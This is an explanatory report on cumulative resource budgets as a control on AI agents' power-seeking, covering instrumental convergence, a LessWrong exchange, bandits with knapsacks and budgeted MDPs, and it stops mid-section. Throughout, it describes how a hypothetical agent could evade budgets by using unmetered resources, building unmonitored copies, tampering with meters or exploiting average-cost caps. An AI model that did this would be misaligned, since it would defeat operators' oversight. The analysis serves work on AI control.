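# Cumulative resource budgets as a limit on AI agents' acquisition of power

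## What a cumulative budget is and why agents gather resources

A cumulative budget limits the total amount of a resource that an artificial intelligence (AI) agent may use over a whole task or lifetime. The resource may be money, computing time or a number of actions. An operator might give an agent 100 dollars to organise a small conference and stop it when the money runs out. Such a limit controls cost, but people disagree about whether it also limits how much power the agent can gather if it seeks resources as a means to its goal.

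Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals and beliefs about the external world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A large language model on its own hardly fits this description. It comes closer when a developer builds it into a larger program, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and the program carries out the plan and feeds the results back. Each round uses computing time, and some rounds also use money. The meter is whatever counts this use and charges it against the agent's budget. A hard budget is a much stronger limit than an instruction to be thrifty, because a mechanism outside the agent stops it, or refuses its next action, when it reaches the total.

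### Four kinds of limit

A cumulative budget limits the total an agent can spend, whereas a rate limit restricts only how fast it spends. Suppose an agent rents computers at 10 dollars an hour. Under a rate limit of 10 dollars an hour, it can spend 1,680 dollars a week indefinitely. A cumulative budget of 100 dollars runs out after ten hours of renting, whether those hours fall in a single day or are spread across a year.

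A cap on holdings also differs from a cumulative budget. It limits the resources an agent controls at a given moment, whether or not the agent spent anything to get them. An agent with holdings capped at 100 dollars could spend that sum, receive another 100 and spend that too, for as long as the money kept coming. A cumulative budget would limit this total spending, but it wouldn't stop the agent from owning a million dollars it received for free. A permission determines which actions the agent may take, such as buying from one approved supplier, but not how much it may spend.

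Let c_t be the cost of the agent's step t, and H_t its holdings after that step. A rate limit requires c_t ≤ k at every step, for some constant k. A cumulative budget B requires c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T ≤ B over all T steps. A cap on holdings requires H_t ≤ M at all times, and a permission restricts the agent's steps to an approved set. Only the cap on holdings limits H directly. The worry about power is largely about H, while a budget limits the c's, and most of the dispute is about how closely costs and holdings are connected.

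### Why an agent would gather resources

The usual reason for expecting agents to gather resources is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early version of the argument. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It will therefore develop subgoals of getting more of both, which give it a motive to break into computers and rob banks, even though its original goal looked harmless.

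Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that sufficiently intelligent agents will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals even if their final goals differ widely, because those intermediate goals help achieve almost any final goal. He paired this claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If both are right, an observer who knows only that an agent is highly capable can say little about its final goals but can still make some guesses about its intermediate ones.

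Researchers dispute how good those guesses are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping its present desires. This gives Bostrom some support, but as Tarsney reads him, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. Tarsney himself concludes that the thesis contains an element of truth but may predict rather little. No measure of power ranks all of an agent's options unless one already knows something substantive about its goals. He argues that the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, a budget that really did put such power out of reach would also weaken the grounds for predicting that the agent will seek it, though Tarsney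 does not pursue this point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that extra resources could acquire instrumental value for a system. Whether they do depends on the system and the constraints under which it operates, and a budget is one such constraint.

The case for a cumulative budget requires only that some agents might seek power and that an operator could fail to notice beforehand.

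### Using, acquiring and controlling

"Resource-seeking" covers acquiring, using and controlling resources, which a budget treats very differently. Omohundro already separated the drive to acquire resources from the drive to use them efficiently, and the chess robot shows why control should be a separate category. The robot uses a resource when it uses an hour of computing time on a difficult endgame. It acquires one when it breaks into somebody else's computer. It controls that computer for as long as it can use it and keep others from using it, even if the machine sits idle. Self-Aware Systems gives the motive for control by arguing that an agent will prefer to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and gains a first-mover advantage in preventing others from using them.

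A meter on spending records what an agent uses, so it registers an acquisition only to the extent that acquiring something uses money or computation. The amount used may be far less than the value of what the agent gains. An agent that guesses an administrator's password uses a few seconds of computing time, and keeping the password uses nothing. The drive towards efficiency makes this worse, because an agent with little to spend has more reason to look for things that don't count against its budget.

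Holdings are also only one source of power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Tarsney writes that an agent can also increase its power by gaining information or improving its own thinking. For example, an agent could become much more powerful during a task without adding to its holdings, by learning how its operator's security works.

### The street-lamp exchange

Readers of LessWrong, a community blog, had an early argument over budgets while commenting on an interview. Alexander Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu, was sending AI researchers questions about the risks of their field. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series to 2011–2013, while AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* has it starting in 2011 and probably ending in 2012, so the exchange most likely took place in 2011 or 2012. One researcher, Pat Hayes, had put the chance of human extinction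 from badly designed AI at zero and compared a superintelligent question-answering machine to an unworldly boffin who only wants to be left alone to think. A reader objected that the more resources such a machine gathers, the more thinking it can do.

Another reader suggested giving AI systems narrow, bounded goals. Critics replied that a narrow goal does not guarantee a narrow influence. For example, a system built to keep the light constant on one street corner would have a reason to interfere with the Sun, because daylight varies. An engineer in the thread answered that people would ask only for light within a broad, usable range, not for constant light. The critics responded that even a controller that accepted light at the low end of that range would have to account for the chance that people might remove the lamp or use up energy it would need later.

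So the engineer wrote down a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them:

utility = F(light at the detector) − G(resources used)

F levels off once the light is within the band, falls away smoothly on either side, and accumulates only for the next five years, after which people would reassess the system. G is convex, meaning that each further unit of resources adds a larger penalty than the one before, and it might rise sharply at some level far above reasonable use. This controller would still resist premature removal and give some thought to asteroids. But thinking uses resources too, so it would drop any worry for which it expected no remedy worth the resources. It might even reject a plan certain to succeed if the penalty for the resources used exceeded the value of the light. Another participant found nothing obviously wrong with such a "resource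 budget" and called it "an obvious containment strategy", but admitted to not having quite defined resources. The engineer granted that the system would have to value resources correctly and that its valuations might be open to tampering.

The strongest objection was that trying to minimise G could lead the controller to seek power. The controller could improve its own intelligence, earn a fortune on the stock market and buy a generator, so that its thinking no longer used any resources that counted towards G. It could then take over the world to stop anyone interfering with its generators. If the monitor were inside the controller, the controller could also build a copy of itself without the monitor. The engineer replied that "resources used" meant everything directed towards the goal, whatever its origin, so money earned on the stock market would still count when the controller spent it.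 The engineer conceded that "directed towards this goal" is hard to define for a machine, but argued that a system able to devise such plans must already reason about causes well enough to apply the definition. The objector found this plausible, provided the accounting also covered a copy that ignored resource use and hid its activities from the original.

The engineer won the argument in theory, but no existing bank account or computing bill comes close to counting everything an agent and its offspring ever direct towards a goal, as the definition requires. Some of the same difficulty appears in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the rare cases that would limit an AI's growth and power. That goal would limit them if "using" resources included the generator.

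G also differs from a hard budget in that it is part of the agent's own preferences. It works only while the agent keeps those preferences and measures cost honestly, whereas a hard budget depends on neither condition. A hard budget still has the generator problem, though, because an agent that wants to accomplish more than its budget allows gains from any resource the meter misses.

### What a budget bounds

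A little bookkeeping makes the connection between spending and holdings exact. It is this report's own and comes from none of the works cited. Suppose that each step adds to the agent's holdings at most r times the step's metered cost, plus an unmetered gain u_t. Here r is the greatest value that a dollar of metered spending can bring in, and an unmetered resource is anything useful to the agent whose use no budget is charged for. Leave the unspent part of the budget out of the holdings. Adding up all the steps gives

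total gain ≤ r(c_1 + … + c_T) + (u_1 + … + u_T) ≤ rB + (u_1 + … + u_T),

because the costs together cannot exceed B. The sum assumes gross accounting, in which every outlay counts against the budget for good. Under net accounting earnings refill the budget, and total outlays can then go well beyond B.

Suppose the budget B is 100 dollars and each dollar buys at most 2 dollars' worth of resources, so r = 2. Every step costs at least 2 dollars, so the agent can take at most 50 steps. On each step it might also pick up at most 3 dollars' worth of something unmetered, such as free trial computing. The agent can then gain at most 200 dollars' worth of resources from spending and 150 from free trials, or 350 in total. Halving the budget halves both parts, to 100 and 75. The limit on free trials depends on the charge for every step. If the agent could sign up for them at no metered cost, it could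 do so indefinitely, and its gains from them would have no limit at any value of B.

The inequality always holds because r and the u's are defined to be large enough. It is useful only if someone can assign values to them before the agent runs. That is not easy, especially for r, which has to be the best return available at any step, including late steps, when earlier gains have made the agent more capable.

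Defenders of hard budgets argue that if every useful action uses up part of an agent's budget, and the agent stops when too little is left for another, it can gather only a limited amount of resources, whatever its goal. Critics reply that limiting what an agent uses does not limit what it gains, and formal models of resource acquisition express this point mathematically. Others would rather limit the agent's goal, or its impact on the world, so that it has little reason to gather resources. However, an agent may be able to get around a penalty on impact by building a subagent, another system that acts for it.

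The inequality shows where they differ. The bound is useful only if B is a real ceiling, which depends on whether the budget mechanism can stop spending before it happens and whether the agent can interfere with that mechanism. The u's depend on what the meter leaves out, such as the lamp's generator. B also covers only one agent, so ten copies with 100 dollars each have 1,000 dollars between them, and spending by a copy without a meter isn't counted in B at all. The agent chooses its own steps and may choose differently with 5 dollars left than with 95, so its behaviour under scarcity has to be tested by experiment. The size of r may matter more than all of these, since a budget of 100 dollars allows metered gains of 200 dollars at r = 2 and 100,000 dollars at r = 1,000.

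## The case for hard budgets: bandits with knapsacks

The strongest argument for hard budgets is that they limit an agent whatever its goal is, because it must act to achieve that goal and every action uses resources. The operator doesn't need to understand the agent's goal or read its reasoning. A meter and a mechanism that refuses any action exceeding the remaining budget are enough, and the operator can set a smaller budget for an agent they trust less.

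The argument is only useful if the operator can work out how much an agent could achieve with a given budget, and how much useful work a smaller budget would sacrifice. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) presents a model for working out both under idealised conditions. Its intended uses were for retailers with limited stock and advertisers with limited funds, but the mathematics applies to any decision-maker that uses up a fixed supply.

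### Arms, costs and the stop

Bandit problems take their name from slot machines. In each round a learner pulls one of several arms, or actions, and sees the reward from that arm but not what the others would have given. It must split its rounds between trying arms to learn about them and pulling the one that looks best so far. In a knapsack problem, the goal is to pack a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. In the combined problem, each pull uses up some of d resources, and the learner starts with a budget B_i of each resource i.

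Each pull gives a reward between 0 and 1 and uses between 0 and 1 units of every resource. Both amounts are random, with fixed probabilities for each arm that the learner doesn't know at the start. Time is also a resource, with a budget of T rounds, and every pull uses one round. A null arm gives no reward and uses only time, so the learner can always skip a round. The process stops as soon as the total use of any resource exceeds its budget, and the last pull gives no reward.

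Badanidiyuru and colleagues point out that the rule could instead forbid any pull that might exceed a budget. Their results would hardly change, because one pull can overshoot by at most one unit. This alternative is a form of reservation, in which the system sets aside the most an action could consume before running it, and refuses the action if less than that remains in the budget.

For an AI agent, the arms might be searching the web, renting a server or buying a dataset, and the resources might be money, computing time and messages sent. In one of the paper's examples, which comes close to resource-gathering, a buyer with a fixed budget offers prices to a series of sellers. Each accepted offer gets the buyer one item and reduces the budget by the price paid.

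### A ceiling for every policy

Let v(x) be the average reward of arm x and c_i(x) its average use of resource i. Take any policy at all, even one that knows these averages in advance, and let n_x be the number of times it pulls arm x, averaged over many runs. Its expected total reward is then the sum of n_x v(x) over all the arms. Its expected use of resource i is the sum of n_x c_i(x). With reservation in force, use never exceeds B_i in any run, so it cannot exceed B_i on average either. No policy can therefore expect to collect more than the solution of this linear programme:

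maximise Σ n_x v(x)

subject to Σ n_x c_i(x) ≤ B_i for every resource i, and n_x ≥ 0 for every arm x.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and a budget of 100 units of money. Arm A pays 0.6 on average and costs 0.5. Arm B pays 0.2 and costs 0.05. If the agent pulls arm A a times and arm B b times, the programme maximises 0.6a + 0.2b subject to 0.5a + 0.05b ≤ 100 and a + b ≤ 1,000.

| Policy | Pulls of arm A | Pulls of arm B | Money used | Expected reward |
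|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A throughout, with no budget | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 600 |
| Arm A until the money runs out | 200 | 0 | 100 | 120 |
| Arm B throughout | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Best mix | 111 | 889 | 100 | 244 |

Arm A earns more reward per round, but an agent that pulls only arm A runs out of money after a fifth of its rounds. An agent that pulls only arm B finishes with half its money unspent. The best mix uses up the money and the rounds together, with about 11% of pulls on arm A and 89% on arm B. Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe a case where mixing helps far more. Each of d arms gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of its own separate resource, so an agent that rotates through all the arms collects d times as much as one that sticks to a single arm. An operator who sets separate budgets for money, computing and messages should therefore expect a capable agent to draw on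 all three.

The derivation of the ceiling does not depend on the agent wanting the reward, so v(x) can stand for anything the arms produce, though the paper does not discuss this. Suppose each pull of arm A also adds 0.3 units to the agent's holdings on average, and each pull of arm B adds 0.01. With these numbers, the programme gives a maximum of 60 units, which an agent would reach on average by pulling arm A 200 times. An agent with some other goal would usually end up with less, and no agent could expect more. This is the precise sense in which a budget limits resource-gathering whatever the agent's goal. A lucky run may exceed the ceiling on gains, which applies only to the expected total, but the limit on spending holds on every run.

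### What one more unit is worth

With one more unit of money, the agent in the example could replace some pulls of arm B with pulls of arm A. Each replacement costs an extra 0.45 and yields an extra 0.4 in reward, so the extra unit adds 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89, to the total reward. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget, the amount by which the best possible total rises when the budget rises by one unit. The shadow price of a round is about 0.16.

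These prices give a second proof of the ceiling. The agent's starting supplies are worth 100 × 0.889 + 1,000 × 0.156 = 244. A pull of arm A uses 0.5 units of money and one round, together worth 0.6, and yields a reward of 0.6. A pull of arm B uses supplies worth 0.2 and yields 0.2. The null arm uses a round and yields nothing. Since no arm yields more than the value of the supplies it uses, the agent's total reward cannot exceed 244. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, by choosing prices at which no arm yields more than the value of what it uses and showing that the reward collected plus the value of the remaining supplies cannot rise on average.

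The shadow price also depends on the size of the budget. Below 50 units, the agent can't afford to pull arm B in every round, and an extra unit buys 20 more pulls, worth 4 in reward. Between 50 and 500 units, the shadow price is 0.89. Above 500, it is zero because the agent can already pull arm A in every round. Cutting the budget by 80%, from 500 to 100 units, reduces the reward by only 59% because the agent gives up its least efficient spending first. The same holds if the reward is something the operator would rather the agent did not have.

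### The cost of not knowing the arms

An agent that doesn't yet know what the arms pay and cost will fall short of the ceiling. Its regret is the gap between OPT, the expected total of the best policy that knows all the averages, and what the agent itself expects to collect. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most of the order of

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where m is the number of arms and B is the smallest budget. The first term is the usual price of finding out which arms pay well, and learners without budgets face it too. The second comes from the budget. Trying out an arm uses up money that the agent then lacks for later pulls, and the share of OPT it loses in this way is about √(m/B).

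In the example, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms come to about 22 and 35, together 23% of the 244 available. If the operator gives the agent 100 times as much money and 100 times as many rounds, they come to about 221 and 346, together 2.3% of 24,444. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In the hardest problems for a learner, all the arms give the same reward but one is slightly cheaper, and the learner has to spend money to find out which one it is.

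A tight budget thus both lowers the ceiling and keeps an inexperienced agent further below it. With a generous budget, the agent's inexperience gives the operator little protection, and the ceiling is almost the only limit on the agent. The same is true of an agent that already knows the arms well when it starts, as one built on a language model trained on a wide range of text might.

In practice an agent can learn the shadow prices while it works. It raises the price of any resource it is using up quickly, and favours arms that give high reward relative to the resources they use, valued at current prices. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) recasts this as a game between two learning algorithms, one that picks arms and one that picks a resource. The first gains from reward and loses from consumption of the chosen resource, while the second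 looks for the resource that is running short. If both play well, their average choices approach the best mix of arms and the right shadow prices.

Some users of such an algorithm may want only a good enough result. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) measure how far an agent's average reward falls short of a fixed target, summed over all rounds. If some mix within the budget beats the target, their method keeps the expected total shortfall below a constant, however many rounds there are. In the worked example, arm B alone meets a target of 0.2 per round for half the money, but no mix within the budget reaches 0.25. They also found that choosing a suitable mix isn't enough, so their method keeps part of the budget in reserve in case a run of pulls uses more than expected and would otherwise exhaust it early.

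### When conditions change

All of this assumes that an arm's average reward and cost never change. Immorlica and colleagues dropped that assumption and let an adversary choose every reward and cost in advance. The learner must then decide how much of its budget to save without being able to predict later rewards and costs.

They show the difficulty with a single rewarding arm that uses 1 unit of budget per pull. For example, suppose there are 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500. The arm yields 0.5 per pull in the first 500 rounds. Afterwards it yields either 1 or nothing, and the learner can't tell which in advance. They compare the learner with the best fixed distribution, which is the best policy that picks arms with the same probabilities in every round. That policy collects 375 if the arm improves and 250 if it fails. A learner that uses 400 units in the first half collects 300 or 200,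 so the benchmark collects 5/4 as much in either case. Using more in the first half lowers the learner's total if the arm improves, and using less lowers it if the arm fails.

Harder versions of this example raise the factor to the order of log T, and Immorlica and colleagues found an algorithm that roughly matches that limit. With 1,000 rounds and one resource besides time, the algorithm is guaranteed only about a seventh of the benchmark, minus a further loss from learning.

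The adversary makes it harder for the agent to use its budget well, but it does not enlarge the budget. The operator can no longer calculate the ceiling from fixed averages, but a condition used in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cruder ceiling. No action may yield a reward of more than α times its cost, apart from exceptions that add up to at most V. Summed over all actions, the total reward is then at most αB + V on every run, even against an adversary. This is the earlier bookkeeping inequality, with α as the best return on a unit of spending and V as the total of unmetered gains. Braverman and colleagues need the condition for their results on learning and do not discuss it as a safety limit.

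Those results concern how an agent should pace its spending. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can do well under changing conditions if it receives a spending plan and is judged only against strategies that follow the plan. Advertising platforms such as Google and Meta already supply such plans. The learner may depart from the plan in any round as long as it stays within the overall budget. The guarantee weakens if the plan leaves very little to spend in some rounds.

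Braverman and colleagues worked out how much freedom those rival strategies can have. They define D as the largest gap at any moment between what a rival has spent and what a reference schedule would have spent by then. The learner's regret grows in proportion to D, on top of the usual regret from learning, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Suppose, for example, that red and blue balls of varying value arrive alternately, and the learner may take half of them, seeing each ball's value before it decides. One rival takes every red ball and the other takes every blue one. The numbers of balls they have taken never differ by more than one, and the learner can stay within a constant of the better rival however long the sequence lasts. If one rival instead uses its whole budget in the first half of the sequence and the other in the second, no learner can guarantee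 staying close to both.

### Keeping spending on schedule

An operator may want to limit an agent's running total as well as its final total. If an agent uses its whole budget in the first hour, the operator has no later chance to notice and intervene. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) requires total resource use after t rounds to stay within ct for every t, where c is the average allowance per round.

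In the worked example c is 0.1. If the agent pulls arm A 111 times in a row, it spends about 55 units when the schedule allows only 11. But if costs are exactly 0.5 and 0.05, it can repeat a cycle of eight pulls of arm B followed by one of arm A. Each cycle costs 0.9 over nine rounds, which is exactly the allowance, and spending never runs ahead of schedule. The agent still collects about 244, so under these conditions the stricter rule doesn't reduce what it collects, and the operator can count on at least half the budget remaining halfway through.

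Random costs make this harder. The simple remedy is to run an ordinary algorithm and skip any round in which the next pull might break the schedule, but an agent that always spends close to its limit has to skip often. Elumar and colleagues' method, SUAK, spends slightly less than its allowance to leave slack for high-cost arms. Its regret grows only logarithmically with T.

Despite that growth rate, the bound is weak over short runs because it contains the factor (1/gap)³, where the gap is the smallest difference between any arm's average cost and c. In the worked example the gap is 0.05, so that factor alone is 8,000, while the agent can lose at most 244. In a simulation with eight arms, SUAK overtook the best of the simpler methods after about 1.4 million rounds.

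Sankararaman and Slivkins (2020), in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis*, give a reason to be cautious about logarithmic regret bounds in general. They proved one for the ordinary total budget when there is only one resource besides time and a single arm is best, and showed that both conditions are essentially necessary. If either fails, regret grows at least like √T across a wide range of problems. The worked example fails the second condition because its best policy mixes two arms. A later bound by other researchers appears to escape this result, but Sankararaman and Slivkins point out that its extra parameters raise it to at least √T wherever their lower bounds apply.

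The schedule has two gaps as a safety measure. An agent that sits idle builds up unspent allowance and can later spend much faster than the average rate. SUAK also doesn't require an end date, and without one, ct grows for as long as the agent runs. The operator then has a limit on the average rate of spending instead of the intended cumulative budget.

### What the guarantee assumes

The ceiling depends on four assumptions: the meter records all consumption, resources are never replenished, the set of arms is fixed, and the agent cannot control the stop. An agent that seeks resources would make all four less likely to hold, most of them without breaking any rule.

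Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, studied errors in metering resource use. A false meter reading does more damage than a false reward because it also distorts the recorded balance, the prices and the decision to stop. They use reservation, which refuses any action unless at least one unit remains in every budget. Recorded use then never exceeds the budget, and true use exceeds it by at most the total error in the readings. If that error is at most 20 units, an operator with 100 units to protect can set the working budget at 80 and keep true use within 100. This works well for errors of known size. But a resource-seeking agent would have reason to prefer actions the meter undercounts, so the total error would grow with its skill at finding them. If each pull used a full unit but the meter always read zero, the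 agent could use 1,000 units in 1,000 rounds on a budget of 100.

In the original model, no arm consumes a negative amount of any resource, so the agent cannot refill its knapsack. An agent that earns money violates this assumption if its operator uses net accounting, which adds earnings back to the budget, although later models do allow knapsacks to refill. Under gross accounting, which counts only spending, the assumption holds for the metered account, but this does not limit how the agent uses earnings held elsewhere.

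The fixed set of arms is the most fragile of the four, because much of what people mean by gaining power is gaining better options. Suppose the agent in the worked example spends its first 40 rounds and 20 units of money building a tool that acts as a new arm, which yields a reward of 0.6 and costs 0.05 per round. Using the tool in all 960 remaining rounds costs 48 units and brings in a reward of 576, more than twice the supposed ceiling of 244, with 32 units left unspent. If the operator had listed that arm at the start, the programme would have given a ceiling of 600, the same as with no budget. The adversarial model of Immorlica and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since its adversary fixes every reward and cost before the first round and nothing the agent does can improve them. A model in which present actions change future options needs policies that depend on both the agent's situation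 and its remaining budget.

In the model, no arm raises the budget, resets the count or delays the stop. A real agent might be able to do these things, because it runs on computers much like those that hold its meter. The shadow price measures what it would gain from each unit it added by tampering. In the example, raising the budget from 100 to 500 would give the agent 356 more in reward, which is more than it can earn within the original budget. An extra unit is worth 4 in reward when the budget is below 50 but only 0.89 above that, so an operator who tightens the budget to be safe may also give the agent a stronger reason to tamper with it.

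## Budgets over long plans: budgeted Markov decision processes

The bandit model gives an agent the same arms in every round, so it cannot represent an agent that spends 20 units of money on a tool and earns far more afterwards. A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent such an investment. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, receives a reward R_r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy has a high expected total reward. Many models also use a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

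In the tool example, the state records how much of the tool the agent has built, and the 40 rounds of building are worthwhile because they lead to a state with a better action. If the operator includes that state in the model, the ceiling for a budget of 100 units is 576 instead of 244. But the operator has to know which states the agent's actions can lead to. An investment missing from the model would let the agent exceed the new ceiling, just as the tool let it exceed the earlier one.

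### Adding a cap on cost

A constrained MDP gives each action a cost R_c(s, a) as well as a reward, and caps the total cost at β. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, write the problem as

maximise E[G_r | s_0 = s] subject to E[G_c | s_0 = s] ≤ β,

where G_r = Σ γ^t R_r(s_t, a_t) is the discounted total of rewards, G_c is the same sum for costs, and E is the average over many runs.

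Discounting costs matters if β is meant to be a budget. With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends 1 dollar at every step forever has a discounted cost of 100 dollars, so it meets a cap of 100 while its actual spending grows without limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a cap on discounted cost need not enforce the matching cap on long-run average cost either. Their algorithm works on the average directly, by keeping a running total of the agent's overspending in the state and making further overspending less attractive as that total rises. With high probability, the total overspend after T steps is at most of the order of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average overspend per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total may keep growing, so the result resembles a rate limit more than a cumulative budget.

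An operator who wants to limit total spending should count every dollar equally, and the numerical examples below do so.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

In a constrained MDP the operator has to choose β before training the agent. A budgeted MDP, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016, makes β an input to the policy, so the operator can change it while the agent is running. Carrara and colleagues do this by enlarging both the state and the action. The augmented state is s̄ = (s, β), and the augmented action is ā = (a, β_a), where β_a is the budget the agent assigns itself for the next step. The budget update is part of the transition rule:

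P̄((s′, β′) | (s, β), (a, β_a)) = P(s′ | s, a) × δ(β′ − β_a).

The δ term puts all the probability on β′ = β_a. The agent's situation changes as before, and its next budget is whatever it chose. It can't choose as large a budget as it likes, because a policy is admissible only if its expected cost from (s, β) onwards is at most β.

A Bellman equation expresses the value of an action as its immediate payoff plus the value of what follows. In a budgeted MDP, the value Q* is a pair of numbers, the expected total reward Q_r and the expected total cost Q_c, and R is the pair (R_r, R_c):

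Q*(s̄, ā) = R(s̄, ā) + γ Σ_s̄′ P̄(s̄′ | s̄, ā) Σ_ā′ π_greedy(ā′ | s̄′; Q*) Q*(s̄′, ā′).

In an ordinary MDP, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest value. Here, π_greedy instead assigns a probability to each augmented action. Among the assignments whose average Q_c is at most β, it picks the one with the highest average Q_r, breaking ties in favour of lower cost. If β lies between the costs of two good actions, it randomises between them. Carrara and colleagues could not prove that repeatedly applying this equation leads to a solution, but it did in their experiments with simulated dialogue and driving.

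A simpler update subtracts each cost from the balance, as a bank does. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, use it to extend bandits with knapsacks to MDPs. If b is the remaining budget and c the cost of the present action, then b′ = b − c, and the best attainable value from step h onwards is

V_h(s, b) = max over a of { R_r(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′, b − c)] } if b ≥ 0, and 0 if b < 0.

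(Their printed equation also stops the agent at exactly zero, but their worked example lets it spend its last unit and carry on, and the version here follows the example.)

Developers of language-model agents now use the same technique. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, subtract the amount each turn uses from the budget and write the total and remaining budgets into the text the model reads next. *SeqRoute* (2026) describes a router that chooses which language model answers each turn of a conversation. Its state is a list of 384 numbers summarising the conversation plus one for the share of the budget left, and the session ends when that share reaches zero. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks the remaining budgets for tool calls and generated text separately.

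### Limits on average and limits on every run

The constraint E[G_c] ≤ β limits the average cost across runs. A policy that spends nothing in 99% of runs and 10,000 dollars in the other 1% has an expected cost of 100 dollars, so it satisfies a cap of 100. In the model of Carrara and colleagues, an agent that starts with β = 100 can do this in a single step by assigning itself a budget of 10,000 with probability 1% and a budget of zero otherwise. β is therefore an allowance of expected cost, whereas b is a balance that the agent can run down.

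If an operator runs 1,000 such agents, about ten of them will spend 10,000 dollars each. The total will be close to the expected 100,000 dollars, but someone worried about power cares most about those ten runs. Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem, because an agent whose expected spending is capped at 1 dollar can still spend 10,000 dollars in one run out of 10,000.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the stricter limit as

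P(c_1 + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k) = 1.

They prove that a policy that is optimal under an expected cap can exceed this limit by any amount, and that lowering the expected cap for safety can give up almost all of the attainable reward. Their own method keeps the total spent so far in the state and permits an action only if its largest possible cost still fits within B, which is the rule of reservation. *Saute RL* (2022) also tracks the remaining budget and requires it to stay non-negative at every step, but it does this by reshaping the objective the agent learns from, so it is not a mechanism outside the agent.

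An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a method that keeps only average spending within budget goes wrong. An agent has a budget of 0.5 and chooses once between two actions. The first always uses 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The second uses either 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8, unless the agent overspends, which ends the run.

| Action | Possible costs | Average cost | Reward without a stop | Expected reward with a stop |
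|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both actions meet an average cap of 0.5, so a method that considers only average cost chooses the second. The agent then overspends and gets nothing in half its runs, and averages 0.1 less per run than it would with the first action. Learning for longer doesn't help, because the method still doesn't limit the cost of each run. Under reservation, the agent couldn't take the second action, because a cost of 1 would not fit within the budget.

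In the tool example, an average cap lets the agent concentrate its spending in some runs and become more capable in them. Suppose the budget is 30 units and each action's reward and cost always equal their averages. If the cap applies to every run, the agent can collect a reward of at most 120. If it applies only on average, the agent can spend nothing in 56% of runs and 68 units in the other 44%, which is enough to build the tool and use it in every remaining round. It then collects 576 in each run where it builds the tool, and 254 on average across all runs.

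A limit can also end up averaged across tasks. Lamb and colleagues point out that if a developer pools the constraint over all the budgets used in training, the agent can exceed tight budgets and make up for it by underspending generous ones. They describe a separate constraint for each budget as the remedy. The effect of a limit on every run also depends on what counts as a run. Chen and colleagues apply their limit within each episode, like a game in which the player restarts with full energy. An AI agent with 100 dollars for each task could spend 100,000 dollars over 1,000 tasks without exceeding its budget, so a lifetime limit needs a balance that carries over from one task to the next.

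The stricter limit makes planning harder. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This is because the knapsack problem is a special case of this planning problem. Planning becomes manageable if costs come in coarse units, such as whole dollars. With two or more budgets, even finding a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard in general.

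This difficulty affects the agent's planning and the operator's forecast, but not enforcement, because a meter only has to add up costs and compare the total with B. The operator can also get a rougher forecast by solving the easier problem, where B limits only the average cost. Every policy that stays within B on every run also stays within B on average, so the best value under the average cap is an upper bound on the best value under the per-run cap. In the tool example with 30 units, that upper bound is 254, while the true maximum is 120.

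### From a total to limits on each step

Two papers from 2026 turn a cumulative budget into a rule about which actions an agent may take next. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) first computes V_C*(s), the lowest expected cost of finishing from state s, and Q_C*(s, a), the lowest expected cost if the agent takes action a first. With a budget of δ, the agent may take only actions for which Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. A larger δ permits more actions. The agent never enters a state where no action is permitted.

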